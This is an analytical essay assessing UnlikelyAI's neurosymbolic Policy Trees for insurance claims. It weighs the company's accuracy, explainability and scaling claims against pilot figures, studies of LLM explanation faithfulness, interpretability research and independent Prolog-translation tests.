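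These numbers are invented, and a real insurer wouldn't have to accept them. It could have a person review every refusal, and the tree makes that review quick because it shows which question the claim failed on. If a claim failed on wear, the reviewer can go straight to the plumber's report.

Tunstall-Pedoe concedes that leaf answers can be wrong. He argues that the possible errors are now "an enumerable list of named, bounded questions", and this is an advantage over asking an LLM whether a claim is covered. When UnlikelyAI tried that, every model made errors. Some answers reflected typical coverage rather than the terms of the policy in question, and the same claim could get different verdicts on successive tries.

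The option of answering "unknown" works well when a date is missing from the file. It helps less when a neural model has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, because the model's "unknown" is also a statistical guess. Tunstall-Pedoe himself makes this criticism of teaching LLMs to abstain.

### Vague wording

Some leaf questions have no clear answer even when all the facts are known. For example, if the pipe was forty years old and thin with corrosion, and it burst on a frosty night, it is unclear whether wear or frost caused the damage.

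Tunstall-Pedoe describes the amount of interpretation to build into the tree as "a dial". At one end, the insurer settles the interpretation during ingestion, perhaps with a rule that wear is the cause if a sound pipe would have survived the night. At the other end, the tree contains only the question "Did wear cause it?", and the neural model interprets "wear" again for each claim. He points out that the more interpretation happens at ingestion, the more of it people can validate in advance.

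That makes the results more uniform, but validation against the original can't show that the interpretation is right, because the original doesn't define wear. The insurer has in effect written a new rule. If a court later reads the policy differently, the insurer would at least know which rule to change, but it may have to review every claim that involved a corroded pipe. The new rule also has its own leaf question, whether a sound pipe would have survived, and answering that takes judgement too.

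The reply that translation happens once also applies only to the policy. Each claim comes with its own letters and photographs, and a neural model may have to interpret those each time. Tunstall-Pedoe calls this a "residue" of neural risk, but it could easily be most of the risk when the policy has clear rules and the evidence is messy.

### Answers written in advance

UnlikelyAI's other published artifact, the Context Free Response, is for answering questions from documents. It is a short statement in ordinary language that is true and complete without any surrounding conversation. A sentence that names the company, the parental leave policy and the employees it applies to qualifies, but "Yes, that's right" doesn't, because its meaning depends on what came before. People or software validate each statement beforehand. When someone asks a relevant question, the system selects the statement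 and reproduces it word for word.

Tunstall-Pedoe claims "a complete guarantee against hallucination" because the system writes nothing new, and says the only possible failure is an irrelevant answer. This is nearly right, since the system can't invent a leave policy. But if the company shortens the qualifying period from a year to six months and nobody updates the statement, employees will get a false answer. The validation could also have missed an error. And a true answer to a slightly different question can mislead, for instance if a part-time employee asks about leave and gets the rule for full-time staff.

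The guarantee limits coverage, because users can only receive answers that somebody has already prepared. That may be fine for a staff handbook, but a claim with an unusual combination of facts needs something like a Policy Tree, which can produce a verdict on a case nobody has seen before.

### Consistency, auditability and explainability

Tunstall-Pedoe promises results that are consistent, explainable and auditable. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that refuses every claim is consistent. If a company logs everything an LLM reads and writes, an auditor can see exactly what happened but may still have no idea why the LLM refused a claim.

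Consistency means that the same case gets the same verdict every time. A Policy Tree guarantees this only once the questions at its leaves have been answered. If a neural model answers "no" to the wear question on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday, the verdict flips even though the claim hasn't changed. The insurer can save Monday's answers and reuse them, so that rerunning the claim gives the same verdict. But two neighbours with identical burst pipes may still get different verdicts if they describe the damage in different words.

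A decision is auditable only if someone can later reconstruct and check it. The tree supplies much of the record, including the answers and clauses behind the verdict, but the insurer must also keep the version of the tree that was in force and the documents the neural model read. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) adds that an auditor will want to know why a step happened when it did, what evidence the neural model considered and how it reached its judgement, and whether the outcome satisfied the formal rules. No single technique covers all of this. The paper recommends marking which parts of an explanation the system guarantees and which are a neural model's best effort. This would be easy in a Policy Tree, where each leaf answer could be labelled with its source.

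An explanation should also show which facts and rules determined the decision. If the insurer refuses a claim because the answer on wear was "yes", anyone can change that answer to "no", run the tree again and see whether the claim would be covered. But the tree doesn't show why the answer was "yes". *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural component produced its symbols.

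This gap may not matter much for a single claim, because a claims handler can read the plumber's report and form an opinion. It matters more if the model keeps mistaking frost damage for wear and the insurer wants to know why.

### What LLM explanations are worth

An LLM can also give reasons for refusing a claim, often in more detail than a Policy Tree, but these may not be why it refused the claim. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers on such written reasoning and found that about a quarter nonetheless treated it as a way to interpret the model.

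In a symbolic system, each recorded step determines the next, so the trace can't diverge from the reasoning. When an LLM writes that it will check a database, that statement doesn't determine what it will look up or do with the result. In *The Trust Ceiling*, Tunstall-Pedoe summarises a stronger argument from the company's ICML 2026 workshop paper. To explain a decision properly, someone has to identify the facts that made the difference, but a neural network doesn't keep its data in the form of separate facts, so "there is nothing to point to". The paper's conclusion is that a system can be fully explainable only if at least one of its components isn't neural.

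An insurer can test whether a fact mattered to an LLM's verdict without looking inside the network. It changes that fact in the claim file, for instance the empty period from 19 days to 40, and sees whether the verdict changes. But the LLM might also change its verdict after a harmless rewording, so the insurer would have to repeat the test many times, whereas one run is enough with a Policy Tree.

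Do LLM explanations lead people to trust wrong answers? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the subject but were unlikely to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from an LLM, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation:

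| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The LLM's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A case for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones, so if anything the trace helped them. The group with no explanation also had the highest rate of "false trust" (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), at 47.3%. The case written afterwards raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by about four percentage points. With roughly 100 judgements of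 wrong answers per group, that increase could easily be chance, and so could the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

Participants rated the one-sided case as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, with 83% of responses favourable, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different LLM had written that case afterwards, so it couldn't have shown how the first LLM reached its answer. People's satisfaction with an explanation is evidently a poor guide to whether it is faithful. UnlikelyAI could face the same problem, since a tidy tree with clause numbers could make a wrong leaf answer look more authoritative than it should. However, Palod and colleagues did not test symbolic explanations, and their participants could not verify the answers, whereas a claims handler who has the policy and the plumber's report can.

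### Could people read the network itself?

If researchers could read a neural network directly, an LLM's own account of its reasoning would matter less. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons, the small units whose activity a network combines to produce its output, are readable. He now thinks that a neuron known for responding to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. It had been the famous example of researchers' long-held view that many neurons do several unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he looked separately at what makes each neuron's activity positive and what makes it negative. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

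*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the debate over the essay. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is harsher, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

Both sides could be right about different things, because knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain how thousands of them produced one answer. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives some hope that the number is manageable. In one model, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai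 (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or a piece of one) as the smallest.

A claim file may run to thousands of tokens, so the research is probably more useful to the engineers who maintain a Policy Tree than to a claims handler. If a neural model keeps returning "yes" to the wear question for pipes that froze, the engineers might be able to find which neurons respond to frost and which to corrosion, and fix the part of the system that the tree doesn't explain.

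## What the tests show and whether the plan can scale

UnlikelyAI announced its first public deployment in June 2025. SBS Insurance Services, which processes claims for insurers, had piloted the software. According to the announcement, printed in Insurance Edge (2025), the software decided 40% of the test claims and passed the rest to people. It kept an audit trail for all of its decisions and got 99% of them right, while LLMs got about 52% right.

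The announcement doesn't include a sample size, which makes the 99% figure hard to interpret. If the software decided 100 claims and got one wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from almost zero to more than 5%. With 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims, the range would be about 0.8% to 1.2%. The companies also didn't say who determined the right answers or how often SBS's claims handlers make mistakes.

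### Why the comparison with LLMs is incomplete

Out of 1,000 claims, the software would decide 400, make 4 mistakes and leave 600 to people. An LLM that decided all 1,000 with 52% accuracy would make 480 mistakes. These mistake counts aren't directly comparable, because the software can leave difficult claims to people.

UnlikelyAI's chief growth officer, Tom Fairey, told Insurance Times that the system answers only when it is at least 99% certain. So the company chose the 99%, and the pilot measured the share of claims the software could decide at that level, which was 40%. The 40% is more informative because a system that can estimate its own certainty reasonably well can usually become more accurate by answering fewer questions.

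A fair test would let the LLM abstain too. For example, SBS could run it five times on each claim and accept the answer only if all five runs agree. How much this would help depends on why the LLMs scored 52%. Suppose there were 1,000 claims, each with a right answer of yes or no, and the LLM answered only the 400 it was most confident about. A score of 52% on all 1,000 means 520 right answers. If the LLM would get at least half of the other 600 claims right, those account for at least 300 of the 520. That leaves at most 220 right answers among the 400, or 55%, so in this case abstaining would hardly help.

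But 52% is a strangely low score for yes/no questions. In an independent test described below, LLMs of the same period scored at least 78% on yes/no questions about an insurance policy. SBS's claims may have been much harder. Or perhaps the right answer was often "don't know", and the LLMs lost points because they had to say yes or no. In that case, letting them abstain could raise their scores considerably.

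The companies also reported a 99% reduction in "miscategorisation" but gave no baseline. The figure may come from a drop from 480 mistakes to 4, which is a 99.2% reduction. If so, most of the 600 claims that the software never decided count towards its success.

### How much the LLMs disagreed

UnlikelyAI also gave the same claims to several LLMs, including DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama. The share of claims classified as covered ranged from 8% to 46%, depending on the LLM. When the company ran a claim through the same LLM again, the answer changed about one time in ten. TechInformed describes the comparison between models as internal tests.

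The two LLMs at the extremes of the range must have disagreed on at least 38% of the claims. If every claim had a right answer of yes or no, at least one of those LLMs was wrong on 19% or more, whichever answers were right. An insurer that picked its LLM carelessly could have refused many valid claims or paid many invalid ones.

But these models date from early 2025, and LLMs have improved a lot since then. UnlikelyAI also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.5 gave incorrect or misleading answers to up to 37% of factual questions. That finding is weak evidence of how well LLMs handle claims, because recalling a fact is a different task from applying a policy the model has been given.

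### Later results from SBS and Lloyds

The later figures for SBS are somewhat better. TechRound's *14. UnlikelyAI*, an undated profile written in the company's voice, reports that the software decides 50% of digital claims with 99% precision and has made claims handlers 1.7 times as productive. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* summarizes a company case study in which SBS uses the software on thousands of claims a month across several kinds of insurance.

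A 1.7-fold productivity gain would be a useful saving, but it suggests that the software may be deciding easier claims than average. If it took over half the claims and the rest needed as much work as before, the same staff could handle twice as many. A gain of 1.7 times would mean that the automated half had taken up only about 41% of their time. However, the figure could also date from when the software decided 40% of claims, which would give a gain of about 1.7 if those claims were typical.

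Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, announced its own trial on 2 July 2025. According to Finextra's *Lloyds Banking Group to test neurosymbolic AI*, the bank planned a proof of concept in its "innovation sandbox", alongside existing AI platforms. Ranil Boteju, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, said the approach would let the bank test features that are transparent and reliable.

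Lloyds itself does not appear to have published any results. QA Financial's 2026 article *Lloyds pushes AI into QE core as testing and governance collide* treats the trial as earlier work and quotes Boteju as saying that the approach "allowed us to test" such features. The rest of the quoted sentence is nearly identical to his 2025 statement, so it is probably the same quotation with the tense changed.

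The only numbers come from the company's side. In TechRound's profile, UnlikelyAI's software reached 94.9% accuracy and 98.1% precision on a "regulated financial task" for Lloyds, while GPT-5 "only reached 70.3%". If both systems had to answer every case, UnlikelyAI's software made 51 mistakes per thousand and GPT-5 made 297, which is a more convincing comparison than the one from SBS. But the profile doesn't include the number of cases, the nature of the task or the instructions GPT-5 received. "Precision" normally means the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, but UnlikelyAI may mean the share of all definite answers that are right. In that case, if unanswered cases count against accuracy, the software answered about 97% of cases.

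Meanwhile, Lloyds has gone ahead with other AI, deploying more than 50 generative AI systems in 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Lloyds Says GenAI Delivered £50m of Value in 2025*. The bank is also starting a four-year programme with the University of Glasgow in which its engineers work alongside LLM-based coding agents. This counts somewhat against the idea of a trust ceiling, although engineers can test code before using it, which customers can't do with a refused claim.

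### Praise is easier to find than independent assessment

No independent test of UnlikelyAI's software appears to be public. Most of the praise comes from people with a stake in the company. Bazil Crowley, director of innovation at SBS, which is a customer, called the approach a "game-changer". Amadeus Capital, an investor, credits the company in *Unlikely AI* with developing products for tasks "previously considered impossible for computers". Trade reporters mostly relayed the announcements, though Recamara was careful to attribute the figures to the companies in *SBS Insurance Services' pilot project with alternative AI system*.

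UnlikelyAI has also won several awards, including the Insurance Times award for claims technology in 2025 and two National AI Awards in 2026. The judges were outsiders, but companies enter such competitions themselves, and reading an entry doesn't test the software on new claims. After the 2026 awards, the company wrote that it was going "back to the work of proving it at scale," in a post reprinted on the job site Simplify's page *Unlikely AI*.

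Simplify also lists objections, including that Lloyds is testing the product but has not committed to using it, and that the big LLM companies are adding their own explainability features. These points are reasonable, but the site names no critics and gives no evidence.

### Independent tests of the same approach

Researchers elsewhere have tested whether translating a policy into logic first helps. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, gave seven LLMs a simplified hospital insurance policy and asked whether it covered each of nine claims. In one version of the test, each LLM answered directly. In another, it translated the policy and the claims into the logic programming language Prolog, and the researchers worked out what the translation implied. They ran each version ten times.

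| LLM | Average accuracy, direct answers | Average accuracy, through Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 89% |

Six of the seven LLMs did worse when they translated into Prolog, mostly because they translated badly. The policy excludes injuries from activities such as firefighting and, separately, anyone aged 80 or over. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the two exclusions with "and", so that only an elderly firefighter would lose cover. GPT-4o sometimes supplied the date of the claim where the rule needed the person's age, and in one trial it got only one claim in nine right. When the Prolog failed to run, as it often did, the researchers reasoned through it by hand, so the scores depend partly on their judgement.

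When answering directly, five of the LLMs got the same seven claims right and the same two wrong in all ten trials, which is much more consistent than you would expect from UnlikelyAI's one-in-ten figure. One of those two was from a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle while he was off duty. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, and the LLMs failed to distinguish being a police officer from being injured on duty. Only o1-preview usually got this claim right when answering directly, and it always got it right when using Prolog.

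This was a harsher test than UnlikelyAI's method would face, because the LLMs produced a new translation of the policy in every trial and nobody corrected it. A single test claim from a 40-year-old firefighter would have exposed DeepSeek-R1's mistake. The experiment does show that checking is essential, and that an unchecked translation can easily be worse than none. Kant and colleagues also gave the LLMs a framework of basic facts to build on, and describe this guided version as promising. But the test used only nine claims, so each one is worth 11 percentage points.

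More recent work is closer to UnlikelyAI's design. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. It turns the policy into executable rules, with tests for each rule and questions for extracting the relevant facts from each contract, much like a Policy Tree with its leaf questions. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) applies logic to two existing benchmarks, RuleArena, which has clear-cut facts, and PolyGuard, whose policies depend more on concepts. Testing the two kinds separately makes sense because logic can't settle whether a corroded pipe burst because of wear or frost.

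None of these researchers tested UnlikelyAI's product. Their work suggests that the basic idea is sound, since they arrived at it too, but it also means that the company has competition. The Innovator lists EY, IBM and AWS among the large companies working on neurosymbolic systems.

### Why earlier projects fell short

Policy Trees need to work for only one document at a time, while UL is supposed to work for everything. Earlier projects with similar ambitions never achieved them. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, employed people to write common-sense knowledge as logical statements. The Semantic Web, which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee began promoting around 2000, relied on website owners to publish their data in a machine-readable form with shared identifiers. This was extra work for the owners and mostly benefited other people.

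In *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, Tunstall-Pedoe argues that symbolic systems failed to scale because skilled engineers had to build them by hand, symbol by symbol and rule by rule, and "the sheer scale of human knowledge outran them all". He thinks LLMs remove this obstacle because they can translate knowledge into symbolic form. UnlikelyAI has already extracted common-sense knowledge from LLMs automatically and put it into symbolic form.

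True Knowledge's record gives this some support, since by his own estimate most of the questions it couldn't answer needed only more facts, templates and rules. LLMs can now help with much of what was missing, because they can extract facts from prose and interpret questions however people phrase them, but three difficulties remain.

Agreeing on a shared UL symbol for the River Thames is fairly easy. Tunstall-Pedoe also wants one for "the legal concept of negligence", but the legal tests for negligence differ from country to country. A single symbol would blur those differences, and a separate symbol for each country would bring back some of the fragmentation that UL is meant to end. Insurance policies have the same problem on a smaller scale, because two insurers may define "accident" differently, but a Policy Tree can use the definition in its own policy.

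**Faithful translation.** Tunstall-Pedoe wants UL to absorb "every conversation, document, and observation". If UL took in a million documents with 100 statements each, at the 98% accuracy that True Knowledge eventually reached, it would contain two million false statements, and no one could afford to have lawyers look for them. STRIDE's economic argument, that one careful check serves many cases, doesn't apply to most of this material because hardly anyone will ever consult it again.

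**Search time.** A larger store gives the software more rules to try at each step. If ten rules fit every question and each leads to one new question, a chain of six steps has a million possible paths. With a hundred rules per question, it has a trillion. UL's designers therefore limit the search, which means the software misses some answers. Tunstall-Pedoe lists tractability among the hard problems the design "tries to confront". A convincing demonstration would show how response times and the share of questions answered change as the store grows from, say, a million passages to a billion.

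He describes the route from today's products to UL as continuous. He writes that a Policy Tree can use shared symbols and that the company's retrieval software already runs on global identifiers. This approach is sensible because each stage can earn money. But a thousand successful Policy Trees would show only that the method works on documents somebody has paid to check.

### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would doubt the plan for a more general reason. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, the winning programs searched enormous numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods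 that learned from data later beat methods built on human knowledge.

The lesson fits Cyc well but UnlikelyAI less so, because UnlikelyAI uses LLMs to do the translating and benefits whenever they improve. The rules in an insurance policy are also terms the insurer agreed to, not a researcher's theory of how experts think, so a correct decision has to follow them however much computing power is available. The lesson could still hurt the company if LLMs become accurate and consistent enough at applying a policy directly, because fewer insurers would then pay for a carefully checked tree.

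William Regli's "two-headed beast" remark concerns a separate problem, the difficulty of designing an all-purpose hybrid. Regli also co-wrote a 2025 review of neurosymbolic research, which, according to Kant and colleagues, found substantial progress in learning and inference but significant gaps in explainability. Explainability is one of the things UnlikelyAI sells. Sutton and Regli were both writing about the field as a whole, not UnlikelyAI.

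### Letting the LLM lead

Tunstall-Pedoe wants neural models "at the edges" and symbolic reasoning at the core. An alternative has emerged in mathematics, where LLMs wrote major proofs in late 2026 and proof checkers verified them. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The LLM chooses the strategy and writes every line, and it can make any number of bad attempts because the checker rejects them.

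This weakens his point about the 2025 olympiad medals, which counted only because examiners had checked the proofs. With a proof checker, a general-purpose LLM can do the reasoning itself and the result is still certain. He could fairly reply that a proof checker is symbolic software, so the combination is neurosymbolic too. But he argues against putting the neural model in control, as this combination does.

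The method works only when someone has stated the problem formally. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. For insurance, somebody would still have to translate the policy into logic, and the checker couldn't verify the plumber's report. Once a good Policy Tree exists, working out the verdict is trivial, so an LLM leading the reasoning would have little to do.

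It could help UL much more, because checking a chain of reasoning takes far less computation than finding one. An LLM could guess which twenty rules lead to the answer, and UL's software would need to check only those twenty steps. A wrong guess would only waste a little time. The software would still have trouble confirming that the answer is "don't know", since the LLM's failure to find a chain doesn't prove that none exists.
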